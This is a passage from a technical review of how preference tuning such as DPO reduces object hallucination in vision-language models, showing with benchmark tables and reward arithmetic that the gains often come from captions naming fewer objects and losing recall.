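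Yue and colleagues then trained the model further on its usual instruction data but stopped penalising it for predicting EOS where the example text continued. The average caption shrank from 100.6 to 76.2 words, CHAIRi fell from 15.4 to 11.3, and recall fell from 77.1% to 74.3%. This training involved no preferences, yet hallucination and recall both fell, as they did in the four tuned models. For another model, MiniGPT-v2, CHAIRi fell from 11.1 to 9.8 but recall stayed at about 66%.

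### Why matching length gives a different answer

A more obvious control is to compare captions of equal length. Lee tried this with the same EOS bias, and it reproduced only 0% to 24% of the gain.

The base model's captions need little shortening to match the tuned models' in length, because the tuned models write long captions about few objects. RLAIF-V's captions are longer than the base model's, so the base model doesn't have to stop early, and the reproduced share is zero by construction. Matching the tuned models' recall requires much larger cuts.

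| At equal recall, first COCO set | Words: tuned / stopped base | Object mentions: tuned / stopped base | Captions with a false object: tuned / stopped base |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 93.4 / 51.8 | 5.5 / 4.6 | 14.8% / 22.4% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 77.6 / 47.6 | 5.9 / 4.2 | 14.0% / 18.6% |
| CSR | 75.1 / 49.2 | 6.2 / 4.3 | 21.0% / 20.0% |
| HA-DPO | 83.5 / 66.5 | 7.2 / 5.8 | 38.6% / 34.6% |

The base model names as large a share of the objects in 52 words as RLAIF-V does in 93. A developer who checked only caption length would conclude that RLAIF-V had become more accurate without describing less of the image.

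The table also shows why reproducing a result doesn't necessarily explain it. The tuned models reach a similar recall by writing longer, sparser text, not by stopping early, and Lee does not claim that training taught them to stop sooner.

### What remains at equal recall

Some of the improvement remains at equal recall. RLAIF-V keeps an advantage of 4.3 to 5.0 points of CHAIRi over the two COCO sets, CHAIR-DPO keeps 2.4 to 4.6, and CSR keeps 1.3 to 2.5. However, CSR's advantage disappears on AMBER, and on the first COCO set its captions contain a false object about as often as those of the early-stopping base model. HA-DPO has no measurable advantage. Its result is −1.5 points on the first COCO set and +1.1 on the second, and both intervals include zero.

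These remainders depend on which alternative the tuned models are compared with, and there are better ones than early stopping. When Lee asked the base model to describe each photograph "briefly", it wrote 74 words on average and kept a recall of 79.0%, while its CHAIRi fell to 11.5. Early stopping gave a CHAIRi of about 13.2 at that recall, though the difference between the two was clearly larger than chance only on AMBER. Changing the prompt thus produced more than a quarter of RLAIF-V's improvement with almost no loss of coverage. A better untrained policy might reproduce more of the improvement that early stopping does not.

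Lee also tested directly whether the tuned models distinguish real objects from false ones. The experiment kept the base model's captions fixed and measured the probability each tuned model assigned to the object words in them. RLAIF-V lowered the log-probability of real objects by 2.70 on average and of false objects by 6.92, making a typical real object about 15 times less likely and a typical false one about 1,000 times less likely. When Lee replaced the photograph with an unrelated one, the gap between real and false objects shrank from 4.21 to 0.85, so RLAIF-V's ability to distinguish them depends on the image.

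For the other three models, the gap was below 0.6 and was no larger with the right photograph than with the wrong one. These models may have become less likely to use words that are often false, whatever the picture contains. RLAIF-V seems to have learned both to recognize false objects better and to name objects less often in general, which would explain why it has the largest remaining advantage and still loses 12 points of recall.

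Better perception did not improve answers to direct questions. On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, RLAIF-V answered "yes" about 34% of the time, compared with 41% to 44% for the base model, and its accuracy was 3.4 to 5.6 points lower. When Lee shifted the base model's answers towards "no" until it answered "yes" as often as a given tuned model, its accuracy came within 0.8 points of that model's in every case. On these questions, tuning seems to have changed little except how readily the models answer "yes".

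### Making the tuned models write longer

If the tuned models lost recall because they stopped too soon, they should regain it by writing more. Lee tested this by reversing the bias, subtracting up to 10 from the EOS logit to keep the tuned models writing. The table gives the best recall each model reached with fewer than 5% of its captions hitting the 512-token limit.

| | Recall lost | Share of the loss recovered | Categories per caption | Added mentions that name a new category |
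|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 12.3 points | 2% | 2.16 → 2.17 | 6% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 15.2 points | 9% | 2.06 → 2.13 | 4% |
| CSR | 14.7 points | 4% | 2.17 → 2.21 | 4% |
| HA-DPO | 4.5 points | 58% | 2.83 → 3.04 | 8% |

CHAIR-DPO's captions grew from 78 to 117 words on average but gained less than a tenth of a category. For the three models with a large loss, 94% to 96% of the added mentions repeated something already in the caption. RLAIF-V, for example, had already described the people and the cake at a wedding party when it added a sentence about the bride and groom enjoying their cake. On AMBER, the three models recovered somewhat more, 8% to 24% of the lost Cover.

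HA-DPO behaved differently. It had lost little recall and recovered much of that loss, but matching the base model's recall took a bias so strong that 61% of its captions hit the token limit. Its share of false categories was then no longer lower than the base model's.

So the tuned models don't omit these objects just because their captions end too soon. The base model could also name many of them. On the first COCO set, its caption of the same photograph includes 47% to 48% of the object categories present in the photograph that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR miss. On AMBER, which also lists background objects, the figure is only 15% to 18%.

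The test doesn't show whether the tuned models could still name the objects under other conditions. Under greedy decoding, a model that has already finished its description may do little except repeat itself. Sampling, or a prompt about the background, might lead it to name more objects. The count also excludes new objects in a category the model has already named, such as a second person.

### Putting the missing objects back

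Since the base model names many of the lost objects, Lee tried to add them to the tuned model's caption without further training. Both models describe the same photograph, and every object category that appears only in the base model's caption becomes a candidate. Each candidate's score is the log-probability that the base model gave to the first token of the object's name at its first mention. If the score is above a threshold, the method appends a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image."

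For CHAIR-DPO the threshold was −1.71, which includes any object whose first token had a probability above about 18%. The handbag scored −0.45, a probability of about 64%. Lee set the thresholds on the first COCO set so that recall would match the base model's, then applied them unchanged to the second set. On the second set, the base model's recall is 80.1%, and 26.9% of its categories are false.

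| Second COCO set | Recall, before → after | False categories, before → after | Appended categories that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 66.4% → 79.2% | 8.4% → 21.6% | 45% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6% → 79.5% | 7.6% → 25.0% | 41% |
| CSR | 64.7% → 79.7% | 12.2% → 25.8% | 45% |
| HA-DPO | 76.3% → 79.5% | 20.9% → 23.9% | 40% |

Recall recovered almost completely, but most of the hallucinations also returned. More than half of the appended categories were not in the photographs. The share of CHAIR-DPO's captions with at least one false object rose from 15.2% to 52.4%, close to the base model's 55.2%. The restored captions still have a lower rate of false categories than the base model's, because the tuned captions they build on contain so few.

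RLAIF-V described one photograph of a truck in 82 words without naming any COCO object category. Restoration added the truck, but it also added a car and a fire hydrant that the base model had hallucinated with high confidence.

In the base model's captions, 73% of the object categories are actually in the image, compared with only 39% to 42% of the categories that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR leave out. The tuned models are therefore more likely to drop the base model's mistakes than its correct objects. Mistakes make up most of what they drop, but they also lose a substantial number of correct objects.

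The base model's confidence helps slightly in telling real candidates from false ones. Given one of each, the real one has the higher score 68% to 69% of the time. Choosing candidates at random instead, to reach about the same recall, raised the rate of false categories by another 1.6 to 3.8 points for these three models. Appending every candidate raised the rate above the base model's. It also raised RLAIF-V's recall to 82.6%, higher than the base model's, so the RLAIF-V captions must have included some real objects that the base model missed.

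Restoration works better when it aims to recover only part of the lost recall. With a stricter threshold, chosen to recover about half of it, RLAIF-V reached 72.3% recall with 12.1% false categories, compared with 17.5% for the base model stopped early at the same recall. CHAIR-DPO also beat early stopping at this level, by 4.4 points. At the full base recall, only RLAIF-V, and not CHAIR-DPO or CSR, still beat a base model stopped slightly early. The appended sentences are formulaic, and Lee makes no claim about how well the restored captions read.

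### Do other tuned models lose coverage?

Lee tested tuned versions of one older 7-billion-parameter model, using greedy decoding and a single prompt, on two sets of photographs that both come from COCO. The experiments count only objects, so they can't show whether the tuned models also became vaguer about colours, numbers or positions. Lee also left out a fifth tuned version, POVID, because its recall had not fallen (81.4%, against 80.5% before tuning). POVID is not a good example of cutting hallucination without losing coverage, because its CHAIRi score barely improved and the share of its captions with a false object rose from 47.2% to 58.0%. But leaving it out means that the four remaining models all lost recall, so they can't show how common the loss is.

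Other training runs on the same base model often show a smaller loss. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained four variants with DPO or a modified form of it. The share of AMBER descriptions with a false object fell from 35.9% to between 25.1% and 26.9%, and Cover fell from 51.7% to between 49.6% and 50.4%. Alqahtani and colleagues did not repeat their runs, and they warn that such averages can't distinguish removing hallucinations from omitting correct content. Lee could not validate another tuned model, OPA-DPO, and so excluded it. The OPA-DPO paper, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), reports Cover of 47.9% and 48.3% for two model sizes, a few points below the usual figure for untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B.

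The size of the loss also depends on how far training moves the model. Compagnoni and colleagues trained CHAIR-DPO with three strengths of the KL penalty, β. Before tuning, 35.0% of the model's AMBER descriptions contained a false object, and Cover was 51.7%. With β at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the share with a false object fell to 18.4%, 16.2% and 14.7%, and Cover fell to 48.7%, 47.4% and 46.6%. The mildest setting, 0.5, was enough to produce most of the reduction in hallucination, and it lowered Cover by three points. On a newer 8-billion-parameter model, LLaVA-MORE, Cover fell from 53.2% to between 49.4% and 50.7%, with no steady decline as β got smaller.

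*Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes its method's slight drop in Cover to an inherent trade-off between covering objects and avoiding false ones. The trade-off is common, and Fazli and colleagues also found it in decoding-time methods, but it can be avoided. In a comparison compiled by Compagnoni and colleagues for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a DPO variant called MFPO raised Cover from 51.7% to 55.7% and cut the share of descriptions with a false object from 35.0% to 22.5%. Another variant, mDPO, raised Cover to 52.4% with a similar reduction in false objects.

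Comparisons between papers need some caution because published scores for the same method can differ widely. Compagnoni and colleagues list a Cover of 49.8% for HA-DPO, which matches Lee's own measurement, but Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) list 33.6% in *DA-DPO*.

The experiments in *DA-DPO* are more useful for comparisons within the study. Qiu and colleagues trained several base models on the same preference pairs, using either ordinary DPO or their own version, DA-DPO, which gives more weight to pairs whose two answers are hard to tell apart. The last two columns give the share of AMBER descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the image.

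| Base model | Cover, base | Cover, DPO | Cover, DA-DPO | False object, base | False object, DA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0% | 58.4% | 57.4% | 36.4% | 28.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52.4% | 61.9% | 59.0% | 33.9% | 32.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 74.8% | 66.5% | 64.1% | 70.4% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 68.0% | 62.5% | 57.6% | 48.8% | 42.3% |

Both LLaVA-1.5 models named more objects after tuning, but the two newer models named fewer. Ordinary DPO also raised the share of descriptions with a false object from 33.9% to 45.7% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, though it hardly changed the share for the 7B model. DA-DPO increased coverage slightly less than ordinary DPO did, but it reduced the share of descriptions with a false object for both models.

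The Qwen run used only 50,000 of the 180,000 pairs, so the four rows aren't perfectly comparable. Still, they suggest that the loss Lee measured also occurs in newer models. LLaVA-OneVision lost over eight points of Cover under ordinary DPO, more than any of Lee's four models lost on AMBER. One possible reason for the split is that the preferred answers mention more than LLaVA-1.5 usually does but less than the newer models do, so training on them makes one model's descriptions fuller and another's thinner.

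## How does the choice of preference pairs affect detail?

DPO trains a model on whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. A developer who always picks the more accurate of two captions may often also pick the shorter one, and the model then learns to write less. Pairs of similar length that differ mainly in their errors seem to avoid this.

### What the DPO loss responds to

DPO scores an answer by how far tuning has moved its probability. For an image and prompt x and an answer y, this implicit reward is

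$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is positive if the tuned model gives the answer a higher probability than the base model did, and negative if it gives a lower one. With y_w for the chosen answer, y_l for the rejected one and D for the data set, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

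where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the chosen caption by 2 and lowers that of the rejected caption by 8. The rewards are then 0.2 and −0.8, their difference is 1, and the loss falls to 0.31.

The gradient shows what the model learns from each pair:

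$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The σ factor sets the size of the update. It is 0.5 before training and 0.27 in the example, and it approaches zero as the model learns the pair. The factor after it directs the update towards the chosen caption and away from the rejected one.

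A caption's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If both captions begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel. At the first token that differs, the update pushes up the logit of the chosen caption's token, pushes down the logit of the rejected caption's token by the same amount, and does not push on any other token's logit. After that, a word that appears in both captions is still pushed up in one and down in the other, but the pushes cancel only approximately because the preceding words differ. The gradient does not depend on why someone preferred the chosen caption.

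### Two pairs for one photograph

Suppose a photograph shows a border collie jumping for a frisbee, a woman on a bench and, half hidden behind her, what is probably a bicycle. A developer could build either of these pairs:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Omission pair | A border collie leaps for a red frisbee. A woman watches from a bench. | A border collie leaps for a red frisbee. A woman watches from a bench. A bicycle leans on a tree. |
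| Insertion pair | A border collie leaps for a red frisbee. A woman watches from a bench. A bicycle leans on a tree. | A border collie leaps for a red frisbee. A woman and a child watch from a bench. A bicycle leans on a tree. |

In the omission pair, a judge who couldn't make out the bicycle preferred the caption without it. The two captions are identical up to the full stop after "bench", where the chosen one has the EOS token and the rejected one has "A". Training therefore makes EOS more probable at that point and the words of the bicycle sentence less probable. The model could learn that this bicycle is doubtful, that bicycles are risky in general, or that two sentences are enough. Across thousands of such pairs, the doubtful object changes but the chosen caption always ends sooner, so stopping early is the easiest lesson to generalise.

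In the insertion pair, the captions split after "A woman", and training makes "and a child" less probable. Both captions then mention the bicycle and end at the same place, so the updates to the probabilities of the bicycle and EOS largely cancel. The model learns not to add the child, but it doesn't learn to stop sooner. It doesn't learn to mention the bicycle either, because both captions do. Teaching it to include real details would require pairs in which the rejected caption leaves one out.

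Training that affects only where a model ends its description can have a similar effect without preference pairs. Yue and colleagues stopped penalising the model for predicting the end-of-sequence (EOS) token where the example text continued. In the AMBER comparison that Compagnoni and colleagues compiled, this lowered Cover for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 51.7% to 49.1% and cut the share of descriptions with a false object from 35.0% to 22.7%. The cut in that share was about three quarters of what CHAIR-DPO achieved at its mildest setting, with a similar loss of coverage.

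### Ranked, injected and corrected answers

CHAIR-DPO, RLAIF-V and CSR all rank answers that the model wrote. For CHAIR-DPO, the model writes two answers to a prompt, and an object detector lists what is in the image. The chosen answer is the one with the smaller share of false object mentions. A caption that correctly names only a dog therefore beats one that names six real objects and one false one. Naming more real objects helps only if the caption also contains an error, because the error then makes up a smaller share of the mentions. If the detector misses a real object, naming it counts as a hallucination.

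Compagnoni and colleagues also compared training with and without ties, which are pairs with equal CHAIR scores and randomly assigned labels. Removing the ties left only pairs that differed in CHAIR score. This discarded nearly 90% of the data, yet it reduced hallucination further and lowered coverage (Cover) by 0.4 to 1.8 points across all six comparisons, which covered two models at three values of β.

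RLAIF-V uses a stronger vision-language model as the judge. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* points out that, with this approach, both answers may contain the same hallucination. Training then does little to discourage it, because the gradient terms for a claim that appears in both answers largely cancel.

Other methods make the second answer in a pair by editing the first. POVID and HALVA inject hallucinations into a correct answer, which gives pairs like the insertion pair above. RLHF-V and HSA-DPO start from the model's own answer and have a person or another model correct it. The correction can replace a wrong colour with the right one, which teaches a detail, or delete the mention of colour, which teaches an omission. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* classifies HA-DPO as a correction method, while *V-DPO* (Xie, Li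 and colleagues, 2024) groups it with methods that generate pairs of accurate and hallucinated answers through data augmentation.

The table shows part of the AMBER comparison in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*. The figures for HALVA, RLHF-V and HSA-DPO come from other papers, and the methods also differ in how much data they use and how they train.

| | How the pairs arise | Cover, before → after | Descriptions with a false object, before → after |
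|---|---|---|---|
| POVID (7B) | Injection | 51.6% → 51.3% | 34.7% → 34.3% |
| HALVA (7B) | Injection | 51.6% → 53.0% | 34.7% → 32.2% |
| HA-DPO (7B) | Correction | 51.6% → 52.1% | 34.7% → 35.6% |
| RLAIF-V (7B) | Ranking | 51.6% → 50.4% | 34.7% → 16.2% |
| RLHF-V (13B) | Correction | 51.9% → 46.1% | 31.8% → 25.1% |
| HSA-DPO (13B) | Correction | 51.9% → 47.3% | 31.8% → 13.4% |

The two injection methods kept coverage but barely reduced hallucination. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* attributes this to the injected errors not being ones the model makes. If the model would never have added a child to the bench, lowering the probability of "and a child" doesn't change what it writes. RLAIF-V looks best here, with a large reduction in hallucination and a loss of 1.2 points of Cover, but the same public model lost about 12 points of recall in Lee's test on COCO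 photographs.

Xie and colleagues compared two sources of pairs more directly by training LLaVA-1.5-7B with ordinary DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. One was the set of human corrections from RLHF-V. The other was a synthetic set that used edited photographs, such as one of a couple cutting a pile of rocks instead of a cake. Each synthetic pair contrasts either two answers to one image or two images for one answer.

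| Training pairs | Cover | Descriptions with a false object |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 51.0% | 36.4% |
| Synthetic | 50.2% | 33.6% |
| Human corrections | 49.7% | 27.3% |

The human corrections reduced coverage slightly more than the synthetic pairs did, but they reduced hallucination about three times as much. For each point of reduction in hallucination, coverage fell roughly half as much with the human corrections as with the synthetic pairs.

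### The same corrections as examples and as pairs

OPA-DPO shows that training a model to imitate corrected answers can add detail, while the preference training that follows removes detail. LLaVA-1.5 answers prompts about 4,800 images. GPT-4V then marks the hallucinations sentence by sentence and corrects them with as few changes as possible. The model learns to imitate the corrected answers, along with reference answers from the RLAIF-V data. It then trains on pairs in which these answers are chosen and its own original answers are rejected.

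The imitation step is there because the base model would almost never write the corrected text itself. According to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, a single small update is enough to give such an answer a high implicit reward. The σ factor then shrinks, and learning stalls while the answer is still too improbable for the model to produce. Without the imitation step, DPO hardly changed the average log-probability of 200 heavily revised answers. If the loss on such a pair still falls, it must be because the rejected answer has become less probable.

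The preference step adds two terms to the ordinary DPO loss. An image term compares an answer's probability given the original photograph with its probability given a copy that has 30% of its pixels masked. An anchor term penalises the model if a chosen answer becomes less probable than it was before this step. The table shows AMBER results for each stage and for versions that omit one of the two terms.

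| | Cover, 7B | False object, 7B | Cover, 13B | False object, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.6% | 34.7% | 51.9% | 31.8% |
| After imitation | 52.8% | 23.2% | 54.1% | 21.4% |
| After the preference step | 47.9% | 11.6% | 48.3% | 12.8% |
| Preference step without the image term | 50.7% | 15.4% | 53.1% | 16.9% |
| Preference step without the anchor | 45.6% | 13.2% | 48.5% | 13.5% |

Imitation raised coverage and cut the number of descriptions with a false object by about a third. The preference step then cut that number much further, but left coverage 4 points below the base model's. The paper describes the resulting models as slightly conservative. They avoid uncertain claims, so their answers are more credible but may leave out ambiguous details.

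Much of this loss appeared only with the image term. The preference step lowered Cover by 4.9 points at 7B and 5.8 at 13B with the term, and by 2.1 and 1.0 without it. The comparison is imperfect because about 16% of descriptions from the models without the term got stuck repeating a phrase and never reached EOS. Still, it suggests that the text pairs alone account for only part of the loss.

### When both answers become less probable

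The anchor addresses a known side effect of DPO. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, it can fall while both captions become less probable. In the earlier example, the chosen caption gained 2 in log-probability and the rejected one lost 8. The loss would be the same if the chosen caption had fallen by 3 and the rejected one by 13. The lost probability would have gone to captions outside the pair, and nothing in the pair determines whether those are detailed.

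*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* reports that chosen answers became less probable during training, and that this hurt performance. The evidence for an effect on coverage is weaker, since removing the anchor lowered Cover by 2.3 points for the 7B model but raised it by 0.2 for the 13B model. Removing the anchor more clearly increased the share of descriptions that got stuck repeating themselves, from 0.6% to 6.7% at 7B and from 0.8% to 4.6% at 13B.

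An anchor is not enough to preserve coverage. In the comparison by Compagnoni and colleagues, the two DPO variants that raised Cover, MFPO and mDPO, both use anchors, but OPA-DPO also uses them and did not raise Cover.

### Pairs that differ in length

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, come closest to isolating the effect of how pairs are built. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B only on image descriptions, using one of three ways to make the pairs:

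- **One-sided hints.** The prompt for one of the two answers includes a hint about which objects are present or absent. A correct hint helps the model write a good answer, and a false hint leads it to hallucinate.
- **Opposite hints.** The prompts for both answers include a hint, one correct and one false.
- **Injection.** The model writes a description, and one sentence, usually a late one, gives way to a phrase such as "The image shows" followed by an absent object. The model then completes the description from there.

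| | Chosen answer, average tokens | Rejected answer, average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided hints | 95 | 185 |
| Opposite hints | 106 | 103 |
| Injection | 173 | 172 |

After training on one-sided hints, the model's captions were more than 70% shorter. This figure measures only length, so it does not show whether the captions lost detail. Khayatan and colleagues report no coverage for these three models and compare their captions on only one photograph. For that photograph, the model trained on one-sided hints wrote a caption that had no hallucinations but was much shorter than the original. The other two models' captions also avoided the original's hallucinations, but stayed closer to its length and correctly named several of its objects.

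The chosen answers were about equally short under one-sided and opposite hints, so imitating short answers can't explain the difference. The one-sided pairs differed in that their rejected answers were twice as long. The captions probably became shorter than the chosen answers. If the untuned model's captions were about as long as the 173-token descriptions used for injection, a 70% cut would leave about 52 tokens, well below the chosen average of 95. DPO can overshoot like this because its loss has no target length and keeps falling as long as the gap between the two answers grows.

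A similar thing happened with yes-or-no answers. Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on two sets of 9,000 pairs, which included questions as well as descriptions. In the first set, the two answers in each pair mentioned the same objects but differed in details. In the second set, one answer mentioned an object that the other did not.

| Training pairs | Recognises objects that are present | Rejects plausible objects that are absent |
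|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 94.9% | 58.5% |
| Answers differ in details | 88.4% | 74.8% |
| Answers differ in objects | 74.7% | 89.0% |

The pairs that differed in objects made the model better at rejecting absent objects but much worse at recognising present ones. Khayatan and colleagues attribute this to that set having more pairs in which the chosen answer denied that an object was there, so the model partly learned to say "no".

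Their final method, HalluVL-DPO, draws its description pairs equally from all three strategies and mixes them with questions about objects. On COCO photographs, it cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a false object from 53% to 12% and raised object F1 from 66.8 to 73.9. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the share fell from 37.8% to 23.4% and F1 rose from 65.5 to 71.1. F1 can rise through precision alone, so these gains don't show that the captions mentioned as many real objects as before. When asked about an attribute of an object in the image, both models also became less likely to acknowledge the object. The rate fell from 100% to 75.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 88.0% to 75.3% for Qwen2-VL-7B.

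In *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) balance their DPO pairs so that chosen and rejected captions have similar average lengths, because longer captions may contain more hallucinations. On a sample of images from an existing caption data set, their captions contained an average of 6.64 visual details, compared with 6.95 in the existing captions, and 73.3% of their captions were free of hallucinations, compared with 29.7% of the existing ones. But the existing captions came from a different model, so the comparison can't show how DPO changed the amount of detail.

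### Tuning that kept or added detail

The strongest counterexample on newer models comes from *MCM-DPO* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025). They developed the method for alt-text, the short image descriptions that screen readers read aloud, but also tested whether it reduces hallucination. MCM-DPO combines the ordinary DPO preference term with six others that also contrast the image or the accompanying text with a mismatched or altered version. For the hallucination test, they trained LLaVA-1.6 on the RLHF-V corrections and measured the results on AMBER.

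| | Cover | Descriptions with a false object |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 61.0% | 48.6% |
| With ordinary DPO | 61.0% | 38.9% |
| With MCM-DPO | 61.2% | 27.9% |

Coverage also stayed the same under ordinary DPO, so the additional terms can't be what preserved it. The additional terms did reduce hallucination much further without lowering Cover. Coverage probably held steady because human correctors changed only the wrong segments of each answer. But corrections from the same project came with a loss of 1.3 points in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, and the published RLHF-V model scores almost 6 points below the 13B base model listed with it. The loss therefore depends on the base model and training settings as well as the source of the pairs.

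DPO can also produce more detailed captions than imitation does. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same 20,000 preference pairs using either supervised tuning, which imitated only the chosen answers, or DPO, which used both the chosen and rejected answers. They scored the models on DetailCaps-4870, a benchmark for detailed captions. Its CAPTURE metric compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in reference captions, while ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording.

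| Size of language model | CAPTURE, supervised | CAPTURE, DPO | ROUGE-L, supervised | ROUGE-L, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 57.07 | 57.64 | 26.65 | 27.37 |
| 1.5B | 58.18 | 59.44 | 27.82 | 27.08 |

The gains in CAPTURE are small, and the table doesn't include the models as they were before this training, so it's unclear whether DPO added detail or supervised tuning removed some. The result also seems to conflict with OPA-DPO, where imitation raised coverage and the preference step lowered it, but the pairs were very different. OPA-DPO's pairs contrasted hallucinated answers with corrected ones, while Song and colleagues used a general collection that includes science and document questions. An answer to such a question can be wrong because it misses or misreads something in the image, so avoiding claims is a less reliable way to match the chosen answers.

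Song and colleagues suggest that the contrast between two answers directs training to the relevant parts of an image. In one pair, both answers mention a woman's pushchair but differ on whether it is empty. When they traced the training signal back to the part of the model that processes the image, DPO's signal concentrated on regions relevant to the question, while the signal from supervised tuning was more scattered. After DPO, this part of the model was also better at locating objects.

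With the 1.5B language model, DPO beat supervised tuning by an average of 1.9 points across 16 question-answering benchmarks. When Song and colleagues kept only pairs whose chosen answer was shorter than 30 words, the advantage shrank to 0.8 points. They suspect that DPO has less to learn from short answers because the chosen and rejected answers differ less in information.

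## Why does penalising errors teach a model to make fewer claims?

Any claim a model adds to a caption might be false. If a reward takes points off for false claims and gives little or nothing for true ones, the best-scoring caption leaves out whatever the model is unsure about, including many details that are in the image. GRPO can make this worse by giving every clause in a caption the same credit. A label list that covers only part of the image can also make it worse. In two recent experiments, rewards that scored clauses or claims separately reduced hallucination with little or no loss of detail.

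### When one more claim pays

Simple arithmetic shows how sure a model should be before it adds a claim. This result is theoretical, and it assumes that the model's confidence is accurate and that training finds the caption with the highest expected reward.

Suppose a model could add one more claim, which is true with probability p. The reward rises by b if the claim is true and falls by c if it is false. The expected change is pb − (1 − p)c, which is positive when

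$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If the reward for a true claim, b, equals the penalty for a false one, c, making a claim raises the expected reward whenever the claim is more likely true than false. If the penalty is three times the reward, the model has to be more than 75% sure. If true claims bring no reward (b = 0), the threshold is 1, so any uncertain claim lowers the expected reward and a certain one leaves it unchanged.

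Many rewards score the caption as a whole, which sets b and c indirectly. Take a caption with N claims, T of them true, for an image with M checkable facts. One more claim changes its expected precision from T/N to (T + p)/(N + 1), which is an improvement only if p is above T/N, the caption's current precision. F1 equals 2T/(N + M), and the same claim changes its expected value to 2(T + p)/(N + M + 1). That is an improvement only if

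$$p > \frac{T}{N+M} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that any classifier with accurate probabilities gets its highest F1 by accepting every label whose probability is above half of the best F1 it can reach.

In the earlier example of an image with 10 facts, caption A made 10 claims, 8 of them true, and caption B made 5 claims, all true.

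| | Confidence needed under precision | Confidence needed under F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption A | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Caption B | 1.00 | 0.33 |

If the model is 60% sure of a bicycle, adding it to caption A lowers expected precision from 80% to 78.2% but raises expected F1 from 80% to 81.9%. Tuning for precision could therefore teach the model to leave the bicycle out, while tuning the same model for F1 on the same photographs could teach it to mention the bicycle. As tuning for precision succeeds, the model drops its least certain claims, which raises the average that the next claim has to beat. Caption B already has perfect precision, so adding a claim can't improve it.

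*Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on text-only models, describes a harsher, binary reward that penalises an answer for any factual inconsistency. If each claim is independently 95% likely to be true, a caption with five claims has a 77% chance of being free of errors, and one with ten claims has a 60% chance. Adding an uncertain claim therefore lowers the expected reward, even if the claim is very likely to be true. The paper also describes a reward based on factual precision that includes terms for detail and relevance to prevent overly short answers.

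F1 has the opposite weakness. Its threshold never exceeds 0.5, so it can reward claims that are more likely false than true. Lipton and colleagues show that a classifier that cannot tell its examples apart maximises expected F1 by labelling them all positive. A captioning model in that position would name every object on the list.

The KL penalty makes these thresholds less sharp. Suppose the base model mentions the bicycle, which is 60% likely to be there, half of the time. By the formula for the ideal tuned model, a reward based on precision multiplies the odds of mentioning it by e^(−0.018/β). The tuned model still mentions the bicycle 45% of the time when β is 0.1, but only 14% of the time when β is 0.01.

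Lee's measurements of LLaVA-1.5-7B fit this arithmetic. Given the base model's precision and F1, an object category needed a 73% chance of being in the image to raise precision, but only a 38% chance to raise F1. Of the categories that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR left out, 39% to 42% were in the image, so leaving them out greatly improved precision but barely changed F1. This doesn't prove that the models learned a confidence threshold, since a model that dropped the same objects for another reason would get the same scores.

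### "Dog" or "border collie"

Similar arithmetic applies to specificity. Suppose a model is 98% sure that an animal is a dog and 60% sure that it is a border collie, and the reward counts either answer as one claim. "Dog" is more likely to be correct and gets the same reward when it is, so its expected reward is higher whatever the values of b and c. In caption A, "dog" clears the precision threshold of 0.8, but "border collie" doesn't.

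With b and c both at 1, "dog" has an expected reward of 0.96 and "border collie" has 0.20. Naming the breed would be the better choice only if a true specific claim earned about 2.3 times as much reward as a true generic one. Object metrics such as CHAIR give no extra credit for specificity.

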